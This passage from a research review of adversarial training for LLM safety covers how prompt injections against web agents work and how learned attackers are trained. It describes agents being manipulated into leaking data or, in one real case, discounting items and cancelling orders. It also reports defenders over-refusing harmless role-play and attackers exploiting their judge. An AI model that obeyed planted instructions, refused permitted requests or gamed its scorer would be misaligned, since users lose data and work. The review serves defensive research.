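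The size of a measured gain depends on the judge. MAGIC uses Qwen3Guard for both training and most of its tests. On HarmBench's plain requests, attack success against Qwen2.5-7B, as judged by Qwen3Guard, fell from 25.0% before training to 1.9% after. In a separate test of unrevised HarmBench requests, judged by GPT-4o, it fell from 25.6% to 13.4%. The Self-RedTeam defender wasn't trained with Qwen3Guard but shows a similar gap, with attack success of 4.7% under Qwen3Guard and 19.4% under GPT-4o, so MAGIC's exploitation of its own judge can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o may detect harm that safety classifiers miss, or the two tests may differ in other ways.

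Results from different papers are even harder to compare. Three groups measured WildJailbreak attack success on Qwen2.5-7B before and after Self-RedTeam training:

| Tested by | Original model | After Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% | 72.6% |
| Wen and colleagues | 70.1% | 44.2% |

The three groups used different judges and test settings, and possibly different versions of the trained model. All three found an improvement, but their estimates range from 17 to 38 percentage points, a spread larger than many of the differences between competing methods.

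A developer can reduce these risks by using one judge only for tests and by having people read a sample of the responses. Ge and colleagues had people rate a sample of their text-only defender's responses, and the improvement was much smaller in the human ratings than in the safety model's scores.

### When the judge has to read an image

None of these games has used images, and Wen and colleagues leave extending MAGIC to them for future work. The reasoning behind the rewards would also apply to vision-language models, but the judge's task would be harder.

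A judge that receives only text can't score some requests correctly, because the harmful part may be in the picture. A long answer will often reveal what the picture showed, but a refusal won't, so the judge can't distinguish justified refusals from the over-refusals it should penalise.

Letting the judge see the picture solves this but also lets the attacker target the judge. Writing or noise in the picture might change the judge's verdict without affecting the defender. If the attacker earns a reward whenever the judge labels an answer unsafe, training encourages it to produce such pictures. Training the defender on them would teach it to refuse harmless requests.

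The judge and the defender may also misread the same picture, since Bao and colleagues' results suggest that vision-language models share some weaknesses. If an edit makes both models mistake a weapon for a toy, the defender gives harmful help and the judge approves it. The attacker gets no reward for this successful attack and learns to avoid such edits, so the loop stops producing the attacks that would be most useful for training the defender.

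One way to limit the problem is to give the judge a trusted description of the harmful aim instead of the picture, as CEMMA does, so that nothing in the picture can influence the judge directly. This works when the aim is known in advance and the attacker can change only the wording. If the attacker can also edit the picture, someone still has to check that the edited request has the same aim, which requires looking at the picture. A program that records which object the attacker added, and where, could do part of this check without a second vision-language model.

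## Training agents that read screenshots and web pages

An agent needs what it reads to do the user's task, so it can't avoid prompt injections by ignoring it all. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel, and one hotel's page contains a planted instruction to send the user's card number to a stranger. The page also lists the prices, so the agent has to use the page while disregarding the instruction.

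Scoring an agent is easier than scoring a chatbot in one respect, because a program can often check what the agent did, such as whether it sent a card number or completed a booking. Training therefore depends less on a judge's opinion of a long answer or a picture. Such checks work only for tasks and harms that the developer has specified in advance.

### Making the finished task part of the reward

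An agent can resist every attack by doing nothing, so developers also reward it for finishing the user's task. *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DMAST, which trains an agent that reads screenshots as well as text. (A different Liu and colleagues built Self-RedTeam.) *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) train agents that read only text. The three systems value the possible outcomes differently, and the table gives the defender's reward in each.

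| Outcome | DMAST | CoER | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task finished, attack failed | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Task unfinished, attack failed | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Task finished, attack succeeded | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Task unfinished, attack succeeded | −1 | −1 | −2 |

DMAST penalizes the agent as much for giving up as for leaking the user's password. The agent can't gain by stopping, but when it is unable to finish, it also has no incentive to protect the data. Under GRPO, a group of attempts with no finished task gets identical rewards, so the agent learns nothing from it, even if some attempts leaked data and others didn't. The untrained DMAST agent finished 14% of one set of tasks under attack. At that rate, a group of eight attempts would contain no finished task about 30% of the time.

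CoER gives a higher reward for stopping safely than for being compromised, but a lower one than for finishing the task safely. Its untrained agent finished safely in 39.6% of cases and fell for the attack in 41.3%, for an average reward of about −0.06. Stopping safely every time would earn −0.2, so even before training the agent earns more by attempting the task.

AgentSafeEvo gives an agent one point for being safe and one for being useful, and subtracts one for failing at either. An agent that books a hotel but leaks the user's card number therefore earns 0, the same as one that safely gives up, though most users would probably not consider these outcomes equally good.

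### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI's GPT-Red applies attacker–defender training to agents on a very large scale. Wallace and colleagues started from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models in ordinary skills, such as web research, handling email and writing code, and added an attacker to them. One training step runs as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a point at which the defender will read outside content, such as a search result. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send out private data or delete a directory.
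2. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original content at that point.
3. The attacker drafts an attack and tries it on the defender. It sees the outcome, sometimes including everything the defender did and the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. It can revise the draft and try again before it submits a final version.
4. Programs and language models check that the final attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns 0.
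5. The final attack goes into the chosen place, and the defender continues from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The drafts in step 3 don't count towards the rewards, so the attacker can use failed attempts to learn about the defender. In a text-only test, Wallace and colleagues gave a frozen attacker a fixed number of queries to the defender. The attacker succeeded in more cases when it revised its attack after each query than when it made the same number of independent attempts.

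The rules in step 4 take the place of the set *S* in the min-max formula. The attacker may change one tool response or a small set of files that an outsider could plausibly control. For example, it may edit a web page that the defender visits, but not the search tool or the file that holds the user's standing instructions for the agent. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of the content it replaces.

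Without rules limiting what the attacker can edit, it could earn rewards by rewriting content that no real adversary could change. The defender might then learn to distrust the user's instructions, which would make it less useful without protecting it against real attacks.

### Pictures as the attack

GPT-Red has two kinds of image tasks. In the first, the defender operates a computer by looking at screenshots, and the attacker controls one region of a web page, such as a banner ad or a comment. The training program chooses the region in advance. In the second, the defender searches the web or retrieves documents, and the attacker adds a picture to the results or replaces one.

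The attacker uses OpenAI's image generator and must submit a finished picture. It can revise the layout and the planted instruction, and reuse parts of the original content. If it replaces a picture, the new one must keep every fact and label needed to answer the user's question. For example, a scanned financial report would still have to show the correct figures, even if the attacker added a note in the margin. This rule keeps the user's task possible, so missing information can't explain a defender's failure.

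These tasks train the defender to treat writing in a picture as information rather than as an order. They probably don't prepare it for pixel noise computed from its gradients, because the attacker has no access to them.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on image tasks than on text. In their written results, they describe successful image attacks but give no separate success rate for them, for either GPT-Red or the models it helped train. The numbers that follow therefore can't show how well those models resist instructions in images.

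### One attacker against many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders with different strengths. They found that including defenders that resist different types of attack encourages the attacker to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

The attacks found for each defender were also tried on the other eight, to check whether the attacker had tailored them to that defender. They did not always transfer well, which suggests that some were tailored. Tailoring adds variety, but a defender trained on attacks aimed at other models may get little practice with its own weaknesses.

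During self-play on text, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker hadn't adapted only to its latest opponent. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed defender. They report, without showing the figures, that these attackers did well mainly against that defender. Both findings fit the earlier comparison, in which self-play produced a more robust defender than frozen attackers did.

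In the full training run, GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and attacked a range of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. When Wallace and colleagues replayed some of its attacks on other GPT versions, they succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

GPT-Red was also tested against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had written prompt injections for agents. GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack, and better when it could test drafts on the defender. GPT-Red did better still. The scenarios and goals differed from those in its training, so its skill carried over to new tasks.

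GPT-Red also worked against a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50.

### GPT-5.6's robustness

OpenAI generated a set of attacks with GPT-Red and included them in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. Wallace and colleagues don't describe GPT-Red also learning from GPT-5.6 during this stage. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for each production model since GPT-5.2. For these models, a round of attacker and defender training is therefore closer to a product release than to a training step, and within each release the defender learns from the attacks of an already trained attacker.

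In the hardest test, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also held back one dataset from each broad kind of task and excluded agentic coding from the attack training. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on every held-out set and 89% on the set where it did best. These results are respectable for attacks chosen to be strong, but GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and the test attacks.

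In the second test, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios. On average, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded, a lower rate than for any earlier model tested. GPT-Red could try drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them, so the test was much closer to an adaptive attack than replaying old attacks would be. However, GPT-Red was trained against older models, and an attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 might do better.

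An adversary who keeps trying would have a higher chance of success than the rate per attempt. But Wallace and colleagues note that the test left out the additional protections in OpenAI's products, so the rate is higher than real attackers would achieve.

The third test replayed the attacks that people had written for the competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The grader recorded one failure, but a person checked it and found that the grader had made a mistake. Because people wrote the attacks, the result doesn't depend on GPT-Red's style. However, they wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and had no chance to adapt to it.

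Resistance to direct injections also improved. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of a set of attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The attacks came from a trained attacker that specialised in this method, which GPT-Red also uses.

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, on its own models. The tests lack a control version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many other ways, some of which may have made it more robust. The best evidence that a learning attacker helps is still the smaller experiment on direct injections, where the researchers changed only the attacker. The written results also omit over-refusal and task completion rates for GPT-5.6, although the researchers say they set out to measure over-refusal.

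### DMAST and the agent's two views of a page

DMAST gives its agent separate image and text views of each page. The image is a screenshot, and the text is an accessibility tree, which lists the page's buttons, fields and other elements. The browser produces both from the same HTML, so an attacker that adds a fake form to the HTML changes both views consistently.

Before each of the agent's steps, the attacker receives the clean page and the user's task and writes a new injection. The injection is meant to make the agent reveal fake private details, such as a password, that the researchers put in the agent's instructions. The attacker can't see these details or the agent's weights. A program detects leaks by searching the agent's actions for the fake details.

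Before training anything, Liu and colleagues tested which view made the agent more vulnerable. They used Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters as both agent and attacker, on 125 small web tasks from the MiniWob++ benchmark. The attacker used the same method throughout, but its changes reached the agent through either view alone or through both. Each row in the table covers 1,000 attempts.

| Changed view | Task finished safely | Data leaked |
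|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36.9% | – |
| Accessibility tree only | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| Screenshot only | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Both | 15.8% | 35.7% |

The screenshot alone caused almost as many leaks as both views together, and the difference is within sampling error. A defence that checks only the text would therefore miss the more effective route. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because the model's safety training consisted mostly of text, but they didn't test this. The attacks reduced the number of finished tasks by about the same amount in all three conditions, so the screenshot's greater effect was specific to leaks.

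### How DMAST trains the agent

DMAST trains a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in three stages. In the first stage, this model imitates successful attacks and successful task runs by the 27-billion-parameter model. Some of the runs contain no attack, so that the agent doesn't learn to treat harmless content as an attack.

The second stage teaches the agent to act as if the attack weren't there. Liu and colleagues take a successful run on clean pages and add an attack to each page, leaving the correct action unchanged. Another model, which sees both the clean and the attacked page, writes a line of reasoning that leads to that action without mentioning the attack. The agent, a smaller model, then learns to reproduce the reasoning and the action from the attacked page.

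This approach keeps the agent on task, but an agent that learns never to mention an attack may fail to warn the user about one. Its reasoning would also be less useful to a developer who monitors it for signs of tampering.

The third stage is self-play with GRPO. A single model plays both roles, as in Self-RedTeam. La Malfa and colleagues criticised that design because the two roles' updates can interfere with each other. For each task, the two roles play a group of complete episodes, and every action in an episode gets the same advantage, based on the episode's final reward. If the agent takes nine sensible steps and leaks a password on the tenth, training makes all ten steps less likely. Episodes in which the same early steps led to success can correct this only if the group includes them.

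Liu and colleagues' game is not strictly zero-sum, although they call it that, because both players get −1 when the agent protects the data but doesn't finish the task. Self-RedTeam's safety theorem therefore wouldn't apply to it without changes.

### DMAST's results

The researchers tested the agent on 28 MiniWob++ tasks kept out of training and on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of more realistic websites. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model supplied the attacks. In the table, ART is an agent trained with reinforcement learning against a fixed set of automated attacks, and the defensive prompt is a set of security instructions. All figures are percentages.

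| Agent | MiniWob++: data leaked | Task finished safely | VisualWebArena: data leaked | Task finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.9 | 14.0 | 41.2 | 6.2 |
| Defensive prompt only | 7.4 | 15.3 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| ART | 14.6 | 21.8 | 30.9 | 8.2 |
| DMAST, first two stages | 15.3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 8.2 |
| DMAST, all stages | 10.8 | 25.7 | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| DMAST with defensive prompt | 4.5 | 25.0 | 7.2 | 8.2 |

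Self-play accounts for most of the improvement in safety. On VisualWebArena, the leak rate fell from 41.2% to 36.7% over the two fine-tuning stages, then to 21.4% after self-play. The fine-tuning stages helped more with task completion on MiniWob++.

DMAST also beats ART on both measures, which suggests that the learning attacker helped. But the paper's main text doesn't specify whether ART also started from the fine-tuned model. If it didn't, the two agents differ in more than the attackers they trained against.

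The defensive prompt prevented more leaks than DMAST did and required almost no training. On VisualWebArena, it seems to have done so partly by keeping the agent from completing tasks, since safe completions fell from 6.2% to 3.1%. However, these percentages are consistent with 6 and 3 tasks out of about 97, so the difference could be due to chance. DMAST's rise to 10.2%, which is consistent with 10 tasks out of 98, could also be due to chance. The increase in finished tasks on MiniWob++ is much less likely to be.

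Combining DMAST with the prompt gave the lowest leak rates on both benchmarks and kept most of the gain in finished tasks. A developer who wants a safe agent would probably use the combination.

The tests use new tasks and unfamiliar websites, but the attacker is the same model that wrote the attacks for the first two training stages. Liu and colleagues did pair agents and attackers from different points in self-play, and found that both had improved. After ten iterations, the agent finished 31.2% of tasks against the original attacker, up from 19.6%, and leaks fell from 7.1% to 4.9%. All the attacks in these experiments are meant to make the agent leak data, so the results don't cover attacks meant to make it buy the wrong item or spread false information.

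### Training in a simulated web

Training on real websites limits the tasks an agent can practise, because someone has to build each site. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan et al., 2026) replaces the website with a world model, a language model that predicts the next page from the current page and the agent's action, such as selecting a menu option. The pages are accessibility trees, so the agent reads text rather than screenshots.

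The system trains three models with about 4 billion parameters each: one that invents tasks, one that attacks, and the agent. The world model and the judge stay frozen. In the first stage there are no attacks. The task writer earns the most for tasks of medium difficulty. If the agent completes a task in a share *p* of its attempts, the reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

$$q(p) = 1-2\,\bigl|p-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigr|$$

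A task earns 1 if the agent completes it half the time, 0.5 if it does so a quarter of the time, and nothing if it always or never does. This avoids groups of identical rewards, which the agent can't learn from.

In the second stage, the attacker inserts one instruction into a page while the agent is working, to try to stop the agent from completing the task. The untrained agent fails about a quarter of the tasks without any attack, so rewarding the attacker for every failure would also reward it for failures it didn't cause.

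Hashmi and colleagues solve this by rewarding only "success flips", which are runs that succeed without the attack but fail with it. They first record several runs without an attack and keep the successful ones. They replay each of these up to a chosen step, insert the attack, and let the agent continue. The attacker's reward is the share of these runs that now fail with the attack visible on the page, minus a penalty for repetition. If three of four clean runs succeeded and two of those three fail with the attack visible, the reward is 2/3 before the penalty. Some flips will still happen by chance, because the replay doesn't reproduce all of the original run's randomness.

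The agent then trains on new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds, and tasks without attacks. The table shows how often the agent completed 150 form-filling tasks, according to the judge. Kimi-K3 is a much stronger attacker that took no part in training.

| Agent | No attack | Attackers from training | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% |
| After the first stage | 79.33% | 54.34% | – |
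| After both stages | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% |

Two thirds of the improvement against the training attackers came in the first stage, before the agent had seen any attacks. Part of the apparent robustness may therefore be ordinary competence, since an agent that is better at filling in forms is less likely to fail when distracted.

When Hashmi and colleagues skipped the first stage, the final agent completed 57.04% of tasks under attack, almost the same as the full system, but only 76.67% without attacks. This suggests that training against an attacker can produce the robustness gain by itself, while the first stage mainly makes the agent more capable.

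The improvement against Kimi-K3 is encouraging because the agent never trained against it. But nobody tested the agent against Kimi-K3 after the first stage alone, so it isn't clear how much of the 7.72-point gain came from training on attacks. Even the final agent completes fewer than a third of its tasks against this attacker, which can insert only one instruction per task.

### Whether the simulated results carry over

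To check the simulator, Hashmi and colleagues ran the same 150 tasks in a real browser, where a program inspected the submitted form. The original agent succeeded 25.56% of the time and the agent from the first stage 44.44%. The gain therefore carries over to real pages, although success rates are much lower than in the simulator. In 36.4% of the later agent's runs, the judge approved the simulated version while the browser version failed, partly because the simulator accepted invalid actions.

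No attacks were run in the browser, and the agents from the second stage weren't tested there, so all the robustness results depend on the simulator and the judge. When the simulator adds an attack, it may also remove a button the agent needs, and nobody checked that the tasks could still be completed. The attacker would then get credit when the agent failed a task that no agent could finish. GPT-Red's rules for replacement pictures are meant to prevent this.

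The measure also differs from DMAST's. It counts completed tasks, so an agent that gets confused and stops scores the same as one that follows the planted instruction. The results can't show how often an attacker got the agent to do something harmful.

### Other systems for text-based agents

ARLAS, an earlier system, also trains a web agent and an attacker together. According to Hashmi and colleagues, the agent trains against every previous version of the attacker, which should help it keep resisting old attacks. The table compares ARLAS with the other systems.

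| System | What the agent reads | What the attacker controls | Opponents in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | Text, screenshots and other images | One tool response or a few files | Many defenders |
| DMAST | Screenshot and accessibility tree | Added page content at every step | The same model in the other role |
| AdvSim2Real | Simulated pages as text | One instruction per task | Current attacker, plus stored attacks |
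| ARLAS | Web content | Instructions planted in given tasks | All earlier attackers |
| CoER | Text from tools | Several injections per task | Current and past versions of both sides |
| AgentSafeEvo | Text from tools | The whole task, including the user's request | Current attacker and defender |

CoER's attacker can plant several instructions in one task and revise each after seeing how the agent responded to the last. Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of training a 9-billion-parameter agent. The fixed attacks in the table follow templates, while the adaptive attacker changes its injections during the task. All figures are percentages.

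| Training | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Tasks finished safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 41.31 | 39.60 |
| Fixed attacks, GRPO | 6.15 | 39.82 | 36.90 |
| Fixed attacks, PPO | 4.96 | 31.03 | 46.70 |
| Learning attacker | 4.56 | 28.14 | 52.93 |
| Learning attacker and past opponents | 4.37 | 25.78 | 54.84 |
| The same, then supervised fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.22 | 76.24 |

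Training the GRPO agent on fixed attacks halved the success rate of those attacks but barely affected the adaptive attacker's, so testing on familiar attacks can be misleading. Agents trained with a learning attacker did better against adaptive attacks, although PPO on fixed attacks had already achieved much of the reduction in adaptive attack success.

The final stage, which used imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning, produced by far the largest drop. Zhang and colleagues had the trained attackers challenge two stronger teacher models, kept the runs in which the teachers finished the task safely, and trained the agent to imitate those runs. In comparisons with the same teachers and amount of data, both the attackers' data and the earlier adversarial training improved the result.

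The final rate of 0.22% is two or three successes in 1,187 cases. The adaptive attacker in this test revises its injections as it goes, but its weights are the same for every defender, so it had not trained against the finished agent.

AgentSafeEvo gives its attacker more freedom by letting it write the user's request, the tool descriptions and the content the tools return, so it can produce jailbreaks and misleading tool descriptions as well as planted instructions. Wang and colleagues found that replacing a frozen attacker that also wrote new tasks throughout training with a learning one reduced attack success from 31.0% to 22.9% on Agent-SafetyBench and from 38.6% to 32.9% on MCP Security Bench. Giving more weight to tasks on which the defender's rewards varied most lowered these rates further, to 17.8% and 31.3%.

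The attacks also transferred to other models. The attacker was trained only against an 8-billion-parameter model, but this training raised its success rate from 43.7% to 80.7% against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5.

On AgentDojo, an existing benchmark of prompt injections, attacks succeeded against the finished AgentSafeEvo defender 6.2% of the time. The defender trained against the frozen attacker did almost as well, at 6.7%. Wang and colleagues also tested the finished defender against the final version of the attacker it trained against, using tasks built from scenarios kept out of training. That attacker succeeded 49.8% of the time, down from 92.6% against the original model.

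## Keeping the attacker from repeating one kind of attack

GPT-Red trains against many defenders partly because an attacker facing just one tends to repeat the same kind of attack. The defender then gets practice against only that kind. All the experiments in this section used text-only attacks.

### How one attack crowds out the others

Under GRPO, an attack can become rarer even though it works, because another attack works more often. Suppose the attacker writes 16 attacks on one harmful request. Eight wrap the request in a story, and six of those succeed. The other eight claim official authority, and four of those succeed. With 10 successes out of 16, each success gets an advantage of +0.775 and each failure −1.291. The totals for the two strategies are

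$$\text{stories: } 6(0.775) - 2(1.291) \approx +2.07 \qquad \text{authority: } 4(0.775) - 4(1.291) \approx -2.07$$

Training therefore makes the attacker less likely to claim authority, although half of those attacks worked. As stories make up more of each group of sampled attacks, the attacker gets fewer chances to learn when claiming authority would work better. Once the attacker stops claiming authority altogether, GRPO can't bring those attacks back, because it scores only the attacks that the model samples.

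In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an attacker trained with GRPO against GPT-4.1 ended up presenting almost every harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

A defender that trains on such attacks may learn to treat fiction in general as a sign of an attack. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-3.1-8B defender on the output of an attacker that had also settled on fictional framings. They then tested the defender on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, which come in ten types. The table shows six of those types.

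| Harmless prompts about | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Safe contexts, such as games and stories | 8% |
| All ten types | 44.4% |

In the Self-RedTeam experiments, the same model answered 92.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts before any such training. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the tradeoff is acceptable because most jailbreaks in use rely on pretence. However, their defender learned to refuse harmless role-play and still failed to stop a set of human-written role-play jailbreaks 27.8% of the time.

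### Mode collapse, overfitting and cycling

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in what the attacker writes. It can happen against any defender, including a frozen one.

An attacker or defender can also overfit to its current opponent, doing well against that version but badly against others. Even an attacker that writes many kinds of attack can overfit if all of them depend on quirks of one defender.

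Cycling takes several rounds to appear. As the defender learns to resist new attacks, it loses its resistance to old ones, so the attacker can return to the old attacks.

Suppose the attacker uses stories in round 1, claims of authority in round 2 and requests disguised as translation exercises in round 3. The defender trains only on the newest attack each time. The attack success rates might look like this (the numbers are invented):

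| Attack | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 | Defender after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (round 1) | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Authority (round 2) | 55% | 10% | 40% |
| Translation (round 3) | 55% | 60% | 10% |

A developer who tests each defender only on the attack it has just trained on sees only the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where every number is 10%, so each round looks like a success. Meanwhile, the success rate of story attacks has climbed back from 10% to 70%. The average across the three attacks is 40% for every defender, so training has changed which attacks work best without reducing the overall weakness. If the attacker returns to stories in round 4, the cycle starts again.

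A cross-play table pairs saved attackers with saved defenders. Each row shows whether defenders forget an attack they had learned to resist. The numbers to the left of the diagonal measure how well new attacks work against old defenders. If they are low, the attacker has probably overfitted to its latest opponent. Wallace and colleagues compared versions of their attacker and defender in this way. The amount of testing grows quickly, since ten rounds give 100 pairings instead of ten.

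Cross-play can't reveal mode collapse. If the attacker uses only stories in all three rounds, a defender that resists them in round 1 will also resist them in later rounds, and the whole table will look excellent. The table includes only attacks that the attacker produced, so it doesn't measure how the defender handles other kinds. Detecting mode collapse requires a separate measure of attack variety.

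### Measuring variety with one number

Most diversity scores compare attacks in pairs. A model called a sentence encoder turns each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

For example, if three attacks have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, their average similarity is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6, so their diversity score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

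The average similarity between attacks doesn't show how many kinds of attack there are. Suppose four attacks form two pairs of near-copies, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.3 between attacks from different pairs. The average is (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3)/6 = 0.5. Four attacks that are all moderately different, with a similarity of 0.5 for every pair, have the same average.

Outputs that aren't attacks can distort the score too. When Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B in Self-RedTeam, about a quarter of the attacker's sampled outputs were refusals to write an attack. A mixture of refusals and attacks could score as more varied than the attacks alone.

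### Three runs in which the attacker narrowed

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce the narrowing with a different defender and track it from update to update. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini. The attacker wrote 1,536 attacks for each of its updates, 16 for each of 96 harmful requests. Its instructions didn't suggest any strategies. Each attack earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise.

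Each round had two attacker updates, both on newly written attacks, followed by one defender update. The defender trained with DPO to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it had given. Its training data also included harmless prompts, for which the preferred response was an answer. Tava did three runs of 12 rounds each.

GRPO can damage an attacker for technical reasons, which might be mistaken for a loss of variety. Tava therefore stabilised the attacker's updates in four ways:

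- Training divides each attack's loss by a constant, 300, instead of by the attack's own length, because dividing by length biases GRPO towards long outputs.
- Each update uses at most 512 attacks with a nonzero advantage, and training skips the update if there are fewer than 64.
- The learning rate rises gradually over the first four steps of each update.
- Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20% within one update.

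After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 requests kept out of training. For each request, Tava measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the attacks, then divided the total across requests by the untrained attacker's total. A score of 1 means the attacker kept all of its original variety, and 0.75 means it lost a quarter.

Before training, Tava defined what would count as narrowing. The score and its entire 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75 at one of three scheduled checks, and the attacker's success rate had to be at least 10 percentage points higher than at the start. The table shows the results, with success rates measured against the untrained defender.

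| Run | Variety, round 4 | Round 8 | Round 12 | Round 12, matched for length | Success rate at start and at round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4%, 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0%, 77% |

All three runs first met the definition at round 12. In two of them, variety rose before it fell, reaching 1.66 after the second update of run 2. Someone running a shorter experiment could have concluded that training makes attacks more varied.

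Some of the measured loss of variety comes from longer attacks. By the end of training, attacks in two of the runs were about twice as long as at the start, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss shrank from about 38% to about 30%. The confidence intervals then extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1, so the attackers still lost variety, though perhaps less than a quarter of it.

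A program also matched each successful attack to the closest of seven strategy descriptions. Fiction and other hypothetical framings grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Requests to put the content in another format, such as a list or a translation, fell from 53% to 16%.

Runs 1 and 3 both had a diversity score of 0.63 at round 12, but the mix of strategies in their successful attacks differed. At the last update, hypothetical framings made up 79% of successful attacks in run 1 but only 32% in run 3, where three other strategies each made up between 17% and 30%.

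Tava stopped the experiment after seeing all three runs' scores fall clearly below 0.75, partly because of the budget, so the final confidence intervals are somewhat optimistic. The study also has no run with a frozen defender, so it doesn't show whether training the defender speeds up or slows down the narrowing. The attacker's median success rate against the current defender rose from 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three, so this defender put little pressure on the attacker to change its most common framing.

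### Whether a learning defender keeps the attacker varied

Liu and colleagues compared self-play, in which the defender also learns, with training an attacker against a fixed defender. In the latest version of their paper, self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse, measured by sentence embeddings, but only about 4% more diverse than the untrained attacker's. Self-play therefore seems mainly to have prevented a loss of variety.

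GPT-4o also sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic, placing the request in a detailed context, in 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker used its most common tactic in 29.8% of its attacks.

To summarise the spread, Liu and colleagues calculated an effective number of tactics from the share *p* of each tactic:

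$$2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If an attacker uses four tactics equally often, *H* is 2 and the effective number is 4. If it uses one of the four much more than the others, the effective number is lower. The effective number was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for training against a fixed defender. Five tactics made up about 99% of the self-play attacks, so even the self-play attacker hardly used the other 30.

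Training the attacker against a defender that also learns doesn't guarantee varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning before each move, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of all the methods they compared.

The two studies are compatible, because Tava compared trained attackers with an untrained one and had no attacker trained against a fixed defender. Self-RedTeam also drew on 26,000 prompts, whereas each of Tava's runs reused the same 96 requests. Self-RedTeam's defender won more often as training went on, so attacks that had stopped working no longer earned a reward.

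### Replaying past failures

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory to self-play. In its system, Safety Self-Play, one model plays both attacker and defender, and a judge scores each answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for fully helping with a harmful request. The defender's reward falls from 1 to 0 as the score rises, and the attacker's reward is 1 minus the defender's.

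If the defender's reward is below 0.5, the attack goes into a pool of failures to revisit. Another pool holds harmful goals for which the attacker failed to find a good attack. The system replays the items with the highest priority, which is

$$(1-\bar r) + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n+1}}$$

Here *r̄* is the latest reward for the item, *n* is the number of times the system has replayed it, and *N* is the number of items in the pool. The first term favours the worst failures, and the second favours items with few replays.

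The second term has much more influence. Each pool levelled off at about 80 items, and at that size the second term is 2.96 for an item that has never been replayed and 1.48 for one replayed three times. If the judge gives whole-number scores, every stored item has a reward of 0 or 0.25, so the first term can differ by only 0.25 between items. The rule therefore mostly replays the pool's items in turn.

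Wang and colleagues tested the defenders with six published attack methods. The table gives the average attack success rates, in percent, calculated from their results.

| Defender | Untrained | Self-play without replay | With random replay | With priority replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
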